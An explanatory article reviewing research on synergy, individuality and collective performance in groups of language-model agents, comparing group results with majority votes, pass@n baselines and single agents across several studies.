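*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of *Y*, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) is the entropy that remains once we know *X*. In this section we measure entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The light has an entropy of one bit. Each switch alone gives zero bits of information about the light, and the two together give one bit.

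That bit is *synergy*, information about a target that several sources give jointly and none gives alone. If one of the switches is covered, the other is useless. *Redundancy* is information that each of several sources gives by itself. When two newspapers print the same football score, a reader who loses one can still get the score from the other. *Unique* information is given by only one source.

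Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend a method that splits the information from two sources into these parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

The information from the first source alone is Red + Un₁, and from the second alone it is Red + Un₂. This gives three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to define one unknown separately, usually redundancy. A common definition sets it equal to the information from whichever source is less informative. For the switches, this gives zero redundancy and one bit of synergy. There are several other definitions, some based on incompatible principles, and Riedl and Rosas don't think any of them is best for every purpose.

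Rearranging the equations gives

Syn = *I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) − *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) − *I*(*X*₂; *Y*) + Red

so a definition that finds more redundancy in the same data also finds more synergy.

Synergy can occur without a new idea. Riedl and Rosas count it as synergy when a chatbot's question reminds someone of an answer they already knew but would not have given alone.

### A guessing game for language models

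Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in groups of language-model agents playing a simple game. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents then learn whether the sum of their numbers was above or below a hidden target. They don't see one another's numbers or know how many other agents there are.

The game is hard because agents that all reason the same way get stuck. Riedl gives the example of ten agents with a target of 55. If they all guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too low, so they all move up to 6. The sum is then 60, which is too high, so they go back to 5. Ten identical guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so this group can never reach 55. It could succeed if five agents guessed 5 and five guessed 6, but the agents cannot discuss who should guess which number.

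The game comes from research on people. *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011) introduced a group task that requires members to complement one another. *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* (Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, 2023) suggests that roles appear when each member tries to complement what they expect the others to do.

Riedl tested three prompts. The *plain* prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The *persona* prompt added a short biography, such as that of a Serbian engineer in Berlin who works on quantum computers and likes classical music. The *theory-of-mind* prompt, named after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds, also included a biography. It told agents to consider what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust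 their own guesses to complement the group. Riedl had therefore partly asked for any roles that appeared in this condition.

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups of ten agents for each prompt. Riedl chose groups of ten because the game seemed hardest for groups of that size. In pilot runs with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Riedl then repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each model and prompt.

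### Three measures and two shuffles

Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target (5.5 for a target of 55) from each guess and classed the result as high or low. In the formulas below, *X*ᵢ,ₜ is agent *i*'s result in round *t*, and *V*ₜ is the group's error, the sum of the guesses minus the target.

*Pairwise synergy* concerns how well two agents' current guesses predict both of their next guesses:

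*I*(*X*ᵢ,ₜ, *X*ⱼ,ₜ; *T*ᵢⱼ,ₜ₊₁) = Unᵢ + Unⱼ + Redᵢⱼ + Synᵢⱼ

The target *T*ᵢⱼ,ₜ₊₁ is the pair of next guesses. A group of ten has 45 pairs, and the group's score is the median Synᵢⱼ across those pairs.

The *whole-minus-parts criterion* comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*. It compares how well the group's error predicts the next error with how well the agents predict it separately:

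*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

If *S* is positive, the group's error contains predictive information that we can't get by adding up what each agent tells us.

The *triplet test* uses three agents at a time. *I*₃ is the information that their current guesses jointly give about the group's next error, and *I*₂ is the same quantity for two of them. The difference

*G*₃ = *I*₃ − max(*I*₂)

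is what the third agent adds to the most informative pair.

Short and noisy records can give positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared each record with shuffled versions of itself. One kind of shuffle swaps guesses between agents within each round. The group's total stays the same, but no agent keeps a consistent role. If the real record scores higher than the shuffled ones, the score must depend on which agent made which guess as well as on any changes in the group's total.

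The other kind of shuffle changes the order of events. The paper's main text describes a version that keeps each agent's own pattern over time but breaks its alignment with the other agents. A score that beat this shuffle could not come from individual habits alone. The appendix describes the version Riedl used for the main results, which cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks for all agents together. A score that beats this shuffle can't come only from how often agents guess high or low, or from simple alternation between two guesses, which looks much the same after the blocks move. But reordering the blocks also breaks up any habit that lasts for many rounds, so such a habit could produce a score that beats the shuffle without any coordination between agents.

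### What the groups did

The table gives the main results for GPT-4.1. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-minus-parts criterion, all groups | *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | *p* = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | *p* = 0.02 |
| Triplets predict the next error (*I*₃), all groups | *p* = 0.97 | *p* = 0.85 | *p* = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

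Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions. On the project's web page, Riedl describes both measures of synergy as significantly elevated in the theory-of-mind condition, but that condition has the weakest evidence for synergy in the paper.

The theory-of-mind groups differed from the others in their stability. In these groups alone, the agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error better than the shuffled records did. Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and even more consistently when they were thinking about the other agents.

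The stability came mostly from redundancy. In the theory-of-mind groups, a third agent added almost no information beyond what the best pair already provided. Riedl attributes this to the fact that agents receive feedback only about the total, so each one adjusts to the total instead of forming a link with a particular partner.

The stable groups did not win significantly more often than the others. Riedl then tested whether synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds predicted success. Neither did alone, but their interaction did, with a coefficient of 0.24 (*p* = 0.014). A one-unit increase in either quantity raised the other's effect on the odds of success by a factor of about 1.27. This makes sense for this game because when the feedback is "too low", the agents need to agree on the direction, but they will overshoot if all ten move up together.

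This is only a correlation, because Riedl randomly assigned the prompts but not the amounts of synergy. A separate analysis estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt slightly increased success by increasing synergy, but the result was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Riedl also had to correct for the 23 per cent of games that ended before the tenth round and so had no score.

Among the other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60 per cent of games with the plain prompt, 75 per cent with personas and 71 per cent with the theory-of-mind prompt. The figures for Qwen3 were 51, 71 and 58 per cent. The small Llama 3.1 8B never won more than 14 per cent, even though its agents differed consistently from one another in at least 80 per cent of groups. Differences between agents are therefore not enough for a group to win often.

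Pooled tests found that triplets predicted the next error in three of the four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but not in Qwen3, whose agents sometimes reasoned in circles. For example, an agent told that 8 was too low and 9 was too high might keep rereading the rules without realising that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling these agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering. Triplets did add information beyond pairs in Qwen3, Gemini and the larger Llama model, so the absence of this effect in GPT-4.1 may not be general.

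### How strong is the evidence for synergy?

On the whole-minus-parts criterion, only about 3.5 per cent of the GPT-4.1 groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, less than the roughly 5 per cent we would expect if no group had any synergy. Yet when Riedl combined the groups' *p*-values using Fisher's method, the overall *p*-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

These results are compatible, because Fisher's method in effect multiplies the *p*-values together, so a slight tendency across hundreds of groups can add up to overwhelming evidence. For 200 groups, a typical *p*-value of about 0.18 would be enough, compared with about 0.37 by chance. The pooled result is evidence of a weak tendency across many groups, but it doesn't show that any particular group is synergistic. It also relies heavily on the shuffled records being a fair comparison. If they differed slightly from what uncoordinated agents would do, that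 error would also add up across the groups.

The records are also short. Estimating pairwise synergy requires a table with 16 cells, one for each combination of two current guesses and two next guesses, but a 15-round game provides only 14 observations. With so few, even random guesses will seem to predict one another. Riedl reduced this bias by adding half an observation to every cell and subtracting the scores of shuffled records.

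Some of the results depended on the analysis. Riedl repeated the test of pairwise synergy after sorting guesses into high, medium and low, which expanded the table to 81 cells. After a correction for simple trends over time, the plain and persona groups still showed synergy, but the theory-of-mind groups did not (*p* = 0.99). Riedl then used a stricter comparison with simulated agents that search mechanically and never coordinate, and only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy (*p* = 0.025). Riedl considers this comparison more informative and attributes the theory-of-mind groups' earlier failure to sparse data. That may be right, but the finding is still tentative because it reversed when the baseline changed.

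As a further check, Riedl used the definition of redundancy based on the less informative source. The paper calls this definition conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But the equation for synergy adds any excess redundancy to the synergy, so the definition would tend to overestimate synergy too.

The whole-minus-parts criterion avoids this problem because it needs no definition of redundancy, but it can miss synergy. Suppose each of ten agents provides the same one bit of information about the group's next error. The criterion subtracts that bit ten times, so a group whose error is perfectly predictable could score 1 − 10 = −9. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat a positive score as sufficient evidence of emergence and a negative score as inconclusive.

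Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, developed a correction that adds the repeated information back. In records of 10,000 time steps from schools of ten fish in a tank, the correction raised the average score from −0.01 to 0.98. Double-counting could also explain why the theory-of-mind groups scored worst on this criterion, since their agents' guesses overlapped heavily. But the correction requires a definition of redundancy, and Sas and colleagues used the same definition that tends to overestimate redundancy.

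All these results come from one game, which Riedl chose because it rewards complementary behaviour. Riedl didn't try to show that a group plays it better than a single agent would.

### Synergy without interaction

Even a perfectly measured positive score doesn't show that the members of a group affect one another. Suppose two strangers in different towns each have a lamp. Every hour, each stranger has a 10 per cent chance of flipping their lamp's switch. Let *V* be whether exactly one lamp is on.

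If the lamps differ now, they will probably differ in an hour, so the current value of *V* gives 0.32 bits of information about its future value. Neither lamp alone gives any information about whether the two will differ. The whole-minus-parts score is therefore 0.32 bits, although the strangers have never met. Pairwise synergy is also positive, at 0.53 bits under both definitions of redundancy that Riedl used.

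The arithmetic is correct, since we do need to see both lamps to predict whether they will differ. But we could study each lamp in isolation and then combine the results, which should be impossible if a group is integrated. Synergy between members is therefore weaker evidence of integration than it first appears. To rule out cases like this, researchers need a baseline that preserves each member's habits, and reordering blocks of two rounds doesn't provide one. Riedl's mechanical searchers are a better baseline, provided they behave much as uncoordinated language models would.

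The agents in the guessing game affect one another, since each agent's guess helps determine the feedback they all receive. This follows from the rules, so we don't need to measure synergy to know it. Synergy measurements are more useful for showing what kind of coordination develops.

### Individuals that carry their past forward

*The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) defines an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. The definition is meant to identify individuals without relying on a visible boundary such as skin or a cell membrane. Individuality in this sense comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others.

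Let *S* be the state of a candidate individual and *E* the state of everything around it. Krakauer and colleagues propose three measures:

- *Organismal individuality*, *A*\* = *I*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *S*ₜ), is how well the system's present predicts its future.
- *Colonial individuality*, *A* = *I*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *S*ₜ|*E*ₜ), is how much the system's present adds to the prediction once we know its surroundings.
- *Environmental determination*, *nC* = *I*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *E*ₜ|*S*ₜ), is how much the surroundings add once we know the system's present.

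In the guessing game, ten agents with steady habits would have high organismal individuality. If they changed their guesses only in response to the feedback, environmental determination would be high instead.

An observer must still decide which parts belong to the individual. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide *n* parts into a system and its surroundings, or 1,022 for ten agents. Choosing the division with the highest *A*\* doesn't work, because adding parts can never lower *A*\*. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest penalizing size.

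In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) adjusted *A*\* for size and applied it to simulated species whose reproduction depended on which other species were present. When mutations were rare, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. As the mutation rate approached the point where no stable population could survive, single species scored highest.

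The lamps show how this approach differs from measuring synergy. The table compares the two strangers' lamps with two other pairs. In the first pair, each lamp takes the state that the other had an hour earlier, with a 10 per cent chance of error. In the second, one switch controls both lamps and has a 10 per cent chance of changing each hour. All values are in bits.

| | Unrelated lamps | Lamps that copy each other | Lamps on one switch |
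|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise synergy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Whole-minus-parts score | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| *A*\* of the pair | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| *A*\* of one lamp | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |

The synergy scores are the same for the unrelated lamps and the lamps that copy each other, but comparing *A*\* for the pair with *A*\* for one lamp distinguishes the two cases. The unrelated pair carries exactly twice as much information as one lamp, so treating the two as a unit gains nothing. When the lamps copy each other, the state of one lamp doesn't help predict that lamp's future, but the state of both helps a lot in predicting the pair's future. The pair is therefore a much better candidate for an individual than either lamp. When both lamps are on one switch, the second lamp adds no information.

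That last case resembles a group of identical language models that always give the same answer. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) points out that exact copies can't be told apart by their contents, because they contain the same information. It distinguishes individuals by intervening on them instead. For example, a researcher could change what one of two copies of a model reads and see whether the other's answers also change.

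### Why integration is not a goal

Things with no goals can pass these tests easily. Rosas and colleagues applied the whole-minus-parts criterion to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. Some patterns of cells hold together and travel across the grid like particles. When Rosas and colleagues made pairs of these particles collide, the types present before a collision predicted the types present afterwards, with a clearly positive score of 0.58. But the rules of the grid already explain the collisions, and saying that the particles want something would not help anyone predict them. Krakauer and colleagues, whose measures apply just as widely, mention whirlpools driven by temperature differences as a possible example of environmental determination.

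Riedl describes the theory-of-mind groups as operating like an "integrated, goal-directed unit", a phrase similar to one in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. The group's behaviour was related to a goal, since the stability measures were based on its distance from the target. But every agent's prompt contained that goal, so ascribing it to the group adds little, as with the thousand copies told to sell insurance. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, because synergy also appears in very simple systems.

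In this game, blocking the group's usual route to its goal wouldn't show whether the group is more than a collection of individuals. If a researcher forced one agent to guess 50 in every round, the others would hear "too high" and lower their guesses. This would look like a group finding another way to its goal, but each agent would do the same if it were pursuing the goal alone. A more informative experiment would give the agents different private aims, none of them about the total, and then test whether the group still brought the total back to the same number after someone disturbed it.

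## When is a group of language models smarter than its members working apart?

Suppose that a team of four language models answers 70 per cent of a set of exam questions correctly, and one model working alone answers 60 per cent. The team's discussions may not explain the difference, because the team probably generated at least four times as much text, and four models might have done just as well without communicating. Measures of synergy can't show whether the discussions helped, because they describe how the members' behaviour fits together, not how good the answers are.

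Extra attempts help even if nobody discusses them. Suppose a model makes three independent attempts at a problem, and each has a 0.4 chance of being right. A majority of the attempts will be right with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

The probability that at least one is right, called *pass@3*, is

1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

The majority does slightly worse than a single attempt here, because each attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. But someone who could recognise the right answer, such as a mathematician with a program that checks proofs, would nearly double their success rate by making three attempts. A manager choosing between three business plans usually can't recognise the right one.

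This arithmetic assumes that every problem is equally hard. If the model always solves 40 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, its average is still 0.4, but three attempts are no better than one. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so researchers have to measure the value of extra attempts.

Early work on groups of language models often didn't compare the group with its members working apart. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues had copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They reported that this debate improved the models' reasoning and factual accuracy. According to a review of this work in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), later studies found that debate rarely beat a majority vote or a single agent with a good prompt.

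### A comparison at equal cost

He and colleagues compare a group with independent agents that run the same model and generate the same amount of text. If the group generates *k* tokens on a task, and one agent working alone generates *c*₁ on average, the group's token budget is worth

*n* = *k* / *c*₁

independent agents. Four members who talk at length might cost as much as nine agents working alone, in which case the group has to compete with nine.

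The comparison has three levels. A group reaches level 1 if it beats one agent, level 2 if it also beats the majority vote of *n* independent agents, and level 3 if it beats their pass@*n*.

No method of choosing among independent answers can reach level 3. Suppose nine agents answer a question separately and a judge picks one of their answers. However good the judge is, its choice will be wrong if all nine answers are wrong. The share of questions the judge gets right therefore can't exceed the share that at least one agent gets right, which is pass@*n*. The same limit applies to a vote or a rule that trusts the most confident agent. A group that beats pass@*n* must be correctly answering some questions that all the agents would have got wrong separately.

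This test is demanding, especially for multiple-choice questions. Six random guesses at a question with three options will include the right answer 91 per cent of the time, but that doesn't help someone who has to choose one of them. A group that beats the vote but falls short of pass@*n* may still be the best practical choice.

The test is lenient toward the group in other ways. It counts the text that agents generate but not what they read, and members of a group have many messages to read. It also compares the group with many short attempts. A single agent that spent the whole budget on one long attempt might do better than either.

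### When every member has the same information

He and colleagues tried three ways of organising groups of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba. Members either debated, posted findings on a shared board, or took subtasks from a coordinator, and every member could see the whole task. The researchers tested the groups on six benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, web research, software repair and algebra proofs.

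None of the methods reliably beat a majority vote with the same token budget on any benchmark. Some did far worse. On software repair, the shared board scored 51 percentage points below the vote. He and colleagues had to adapt the methods to their own software, and this may explain some of the largest losses, because two of the methods got no credit for members that never recorded an answer.

The results were similar with a stronger model. Four debating copies of Qwen3.8-27B answered 89.9 per cent of the science questions correctly, which was not reliably better than one copy and about 5 points below pass@*n*. He and colleagues did beat the vote on four benchmarks by having the 27B model choose among the small models' answers, but this added a more capable model to the group. When another copy of the small model did the choosing, it clearly helped on only one of the four.

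Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a mathematical reason to expect such results. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that one agent can see, and *M* a message that another agent writes on the basis of *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information. This is the *data processing inequality*: a summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal reasoner who sees *C* will therefore do at least as well as one who sees only the summary.

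Real models aren't ideal reasoners, so messages between agents could help them even without adding information, by doing some of the reasoning in advance. Similarly, most people find a sudoku easier when half of it has been filled in, even though the printed numbers already determine the solution.

Tran and Kiela therefore also ran an experiment. They gave a single agent and five kinds of group the same maximum number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several facts in sequence. The single agent could use all the tokens in one attempt, while each group divided them among its members. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent across models and datasets, and the best kind of group, debate, averaged 38.8. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent led the best groups by only 0.3 points. Groups did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, but that was too few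 for either to reason usefully.

A group also did better when the single agent had trouble using its information. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 per cent of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent still did better than a team that worked through the question in steps, but at 70 per cent the team overtook it. Dividing the work may therefore help when information is hard for a model to use, even if every agent has the same information.

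### When each member holds part of the answer

The inequality gives a single agent no advantage if the facts are initially divided among several agents. Suppose four agents must choose one of three towns for a new bank branch. All four know that Ashby has low rents and a busy high street. Only one knows that Ashby's largest employer is closing, only one other knows that a new road will bypass the town, and the remaining two each know of a further problem. Each agent would probably choose Ashby if it worked alone, but together they know enough to avoid it.

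Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that people in this position tend to discuss what everyone already knows. The HiddenBench benchmark gives language models 65 such decisions, each with three options. In a study by He and colleagues, groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents made these decisions. The table shows each group's accuracy, the number of independent agents that would use the same compute, and the group's margin over pass@*n*.

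| What members exchange | Accuracy | Cost in agents | Margin over pass@*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on a shared board | 0.369 | 8.6 | −0.331 |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 0.688 | 8.8 | −0.015 |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts are split | 0.841 | 11.1 | +0.109 |
| All facts, with comments | 0.881 | 7.9 | +0.190 |
| Facts only | 0.959 | 6.2 | +0.310 |
| All facts with comments, plus facts forwarded separately | 0.972 | 6.0 | +0.328 |

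Groups did best when their members passed on facts. Forwarding only the facts worked better than sharing them with comments, and combining the two methods scored slightly higher. In debates, members sent conclusions drawn from a quarter of the private facts, and their readers adopted them. Comments could do harm even when the facts came with them. In one run, an argument misled an agent that had every fact. Forwarding facts also beat pass@*n* with two other Qwen models, by 0.160 and 0.181.

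The size of these margins depends heavily on the comparison. The independent agents in the baseline each hold only some of the facts, so they mostly choose the wrong option. Beating them shows that the group pooled its information. A user who already has all the facts could give them to one agent. In a test by He and colleagues at the same token budget, a single agent given all the facts scored 0.942, which was 0.017 below the group that forwarded only facts.

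Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose reporting such comparisons as a ratio, the *collaboration gain*:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Γ is the group's performance, Φ_M, divided by Φ_S, the best that a single agent can do with the same resources. Collaboration helped if Γ is above 1. For the group that forwarded only facts, Γ is about 1.02 if the single agent starts with all the facts, and about 1.48 if pass@*n* is the divisor instead. Fan and colleagues let the definition of equal resources depend on the task, so for hidden profiles researchers have to decide whether information counts as a resource.

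Sometimes no single agent can have all the information a task needs. The facts may belong to different companies, or there may be too many documents for one agent to read. He et al. simulated the second case with 128 questions about a shared collection of documents, limiting each agent to 12 actions, too few to open every relevant document. Agents that organised themselves often opened the same documents and answered 20.0 per cent of the questions correctly. When a designer assigned the documents to three agents and had a fourth combine their findings, accuracy rose to 93.0 per cent, 75.9 percentage points above pass@*n*.

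That margin depends on the limit of 12 actions. He and colleagues kept only questions that a reader could answer after opening every relevant document, so a single agent allowed more actions might have done nearly as well. The result applies best to tasks where each agent really is limited, such as when a collection is too large for one model to take in or the answer is urgent.

### Groups that choose their own hub

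The designers of these groups decided in advance who would send what to whom. He and colleagues also tested whether identical agents could develop a good interaction structure themselves. In the version of HiddenBench used for this test, each of four Qwen3.8-27B agents could read only one message from another member, but could give its reading allowance away. An agent that collected enough allowances could read every fact and send an analysis to the others. He and colleagues call such an agent a *hub*.

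The groups chose correctly 49.6 per cent of the time without transfers and 67.7 per cent of the time with them. A hub formed in about a third of the runs with transfers. Adding a short planning stage raised accuracy to 82.2 per cent, close to the 86.3 per cent reached by groups whose hub the researchers appointed.

When He and colleagues capped the allowances so that no agent could read everything, the agents formed relays, in which some passed on facts they had received from others. Relays also improved accuracy, from 57.1 to 68.9 per cent on a slightly smaller set of tasks.

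Self-organised groups with free transfers and no planning stage used as many tokens as 21.3 independent agents and scored 0.124 below pass@*n*. Groups with an appointed hub used as many as 11.3 agents. In groups with a planning stage, negotiating took up roughly 41 per cent of all tokens and waiting 26 per cent, so about two thirds went on coordination. Some of the waiting happened because the experiment's rules held back every answer until the sixteenth step unless an analysis had arrived. Even the self-organised groups that couldn't transfer allowances used as many tokens as 20.3 agents.

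Only one of the six models tested, a Qwen model, formed hubs often. Without a planning stage, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b formed them in 4.5 per cent of runs, and the other four models never did. Since gpt-oss-120b is much larger than the Qwen model, size alone can't explain the difference. The result shows that identical agents can organise themselves this way, but it is weak evidence that language models generally do.

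It is also unclear how much the groups discovered by interacting. When He and colleagues had the 27B model write instructions for its own group from the rules of the task alone, it described the same kind of hub. A group that followed these instructions reached 87.9 per cent, using the compute of 9.2 agents. One model could therefore work out the structure without exchanging any messages, and the long negotiations may mostly have settled which agent would be the hub. Agents in an open society, where nobody sets a common task, would have much less information to work from.

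### Learning from the group's own work

He and colleagues then trained groups on their own messages. They built 697 more hidden-profile tasks, 501 for training and 196 for testing. The untrained group, or generation 0, played the training tasks. A member's opening message passed an automatic check only if it stated every private fact the member held and took no position on the answer. They trained generation 1 on the messages that passed, then used the same check on generation 1's messages to train generation 2. For generation 2, they sampled four messages from each member and kept the shortest one that passed.

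A second round of training might help only because it is more training. To test this, He and colleagues trained a control the same way as generation 2, but on messages from the untrained model. The table shows margins over the pass@*n* of untrained agents.

| | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, short debate | −0.253 | −0.028 | +0.159 | −0.033 |
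| Qwen3.8-27B, short debate | −0.009 | +0.201 | +0.284 | +0.016 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, longer debate | −0.498 | −0.077 | +0.117 | |

For the 9B model, the control started from generation 1 and made no progress, so generation 2 needed the newer messages to improve. Generation 2 beat the control by 0.192 in the first training run and by an average of 0.115 in four more. For the 27B model, the second step mainly reduced the number of agents used, from 9.6 to 6.4, while accuracy stayed about the same.

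The models learned to share facts but didn't become better at using them. In a version with longer debates, a 9B agent that received all the facts chose correctly 92.7 per cent of the time before training and 92.6 per cent after the first round of training. On tasks that such agents could solve, the group's accuracy when the facts were split among its members rose by 17.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the improvement came from how the members worked together.

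He and colleagues call this *recursive collective intelligence*, because the group improves its next generation without a teacher or any answer labels. The phrase could suggest more independence than the groups had. Researchers knew that groups do better on hidden profiles when members state their facts and keep their opinions to themselves, and they built this into the check. A group that worked out for itself which of its messages were useful would have achieved something more general.

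Training over several generations gave mixed evidence. On new hidden-profile tasks, groups of the 9B model improved from 50.9 to 88.6 per cent over five generations. The researchers had used these tasks to choose between candidate generations, so the final figure is probably a little high. In a similar three-generation run, groups trained on their joint work stayed far ahead of agents trained on their solo work.

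On block-stacking puzzles, the group's score rose from 61.3 to 95.0 per cent over four generations. But the score for agents' first drafts, written before seeing anyone else's, also rose, from 37.1 to 67.2 per cent. Most of the group's gain could have come from agents improving individually, because He and colleagues didn't train agents separately for comparison on these puzzles.

Another test used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The untrained group scored zero, and the sixth trained generation scored about 4.5 out of 25. A control that kept training on games from one fixed generation stopped at 2.9. The rule for accepting a new generation was fairly loose, and the fifth passed with a gain of only 0.087 points (standard error 0.074), which could easily be luck.

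### Which tasks suit a group?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison across different kinds of work. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group: separate workers whose outputs a program joined, a team under a coordinator, a debate among equals, and a team with both a coordinator and direct contact between members.

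Using a group instead of a single agent lowered scores by an average of 0.3 per cent in relative terms, but the effect varied widely. On financial analysis, coordinated teams scored 63.1 per cent, compared with 34.9 for single agents, a relative improvement of about 81 per cent. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, separate workers scored 17.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 for single agents, a relative loss of 70 per cent.

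Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily the work divides. One agent can read a company's official filings while another searches the news and a third studies its operations. Making an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object, in that order. One team assigned an agent to check an inventory that every member could already see.

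This study mainly tests whether a group beats one agent. Kim and colleagues gave the single agent extra rounds of reasoning to compensate for working alone, but they didn't compare the groups with a majority vote or pass@*n*. The results from their separate workers can't replace those comparisons, because the program joined the outputs without choosing between them.

The budgets may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues report matching the systems' reasoning tokens, but coordinated teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall and had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. This implies that the teams used roughly three times as many tokens in total, so some of the large gain in financial analysis could come from extra computation.

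Kim and colleagues also found that groups help most when a single agent does badly, and suggested that the benefit ends once that agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. In two of the benchmarks, this rule correctly predicted whether the best group would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. But each case had only 20 tasks, and the threshold is imprecise because it is the ratio of two estimated effects, 0.040 and 0.236, the first of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

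The second effect is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for correlations between results from the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues still call the declining benefit their most robust finding because the effect of the single agent's score remains significant. But that effect is positive. It shows that systems do better on tasks where a single agent scores well, which doesn't establish that groups add less on those tasks.

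Yang and Shi (2026) registered their plan in advance and tested the rule on customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* In about 7,950 simulated conversations, customers needed help with flights, shopping or phones. The study compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent talked to the customer, one operated the database and one advised on company policy. A team could generate about four times as much text as a fairly long conversation with the single agent.

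The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 main combinations of model and service, and tied in the other. On average it scored 28 percentage points lower. The rule predicts that a team should help when the single agent scores below 45 per cent. The single agent was clearly below that threshold in only two cases, and the team scored 13 and 22 points lower in those. When there was no limit on its text, the team at best matched the single agent, at 5.5 times the single agent's typical cost.

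Yang and Shi report that the team had a serious defect. Its planner never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, so only about a quarter of its orders to change the database went through exactly as written. A repair raised that share to 72 per cent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with the repaired team. Their results therefore show that a badly informed planner can ruin a team, but not how a better-designed team would do. They are also a limited test of Kim and colleagues' rule, because only two cases were below the threshold.

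*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives conditions under which groups with a fixed budget should improve or collapse, and cites Kim and colleagues' results as support. Apart from a small synthetic check, it relies on experiments others had already published, so it isn't a replication.

Group size may also matter. In tests with up to nine agents, Kim and colleagues found that groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. They suggest that much larger groups may face fundamental barriers, because the number of reasoning turns grows faster than the number of agents. In web-development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Total use kept rising as the teams grew, and token use doesn't measure the quality of the websites.

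### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Much larger groups can still solve very hard problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can make a solution "blow up", meaning that speeds become infinite. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

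If all the agents ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent. The run is strong evidence that a very large group can solve an extremely difficult problem. But we can't tell from the number of agents and hours how much the agents gained from one another's work and how much from the amount of computation.

The right baseline for a computer-checked proof is pass@*n*, because the checker can pick out one correct proof from any number of failures. If each agent working alone had a one in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents would find it. If each agent's chance were one in a billion, 10,000 independent agents would almost certainly all fail, so a proof from the same number of interacting agents would be strong evidence that they had built on one another's results.

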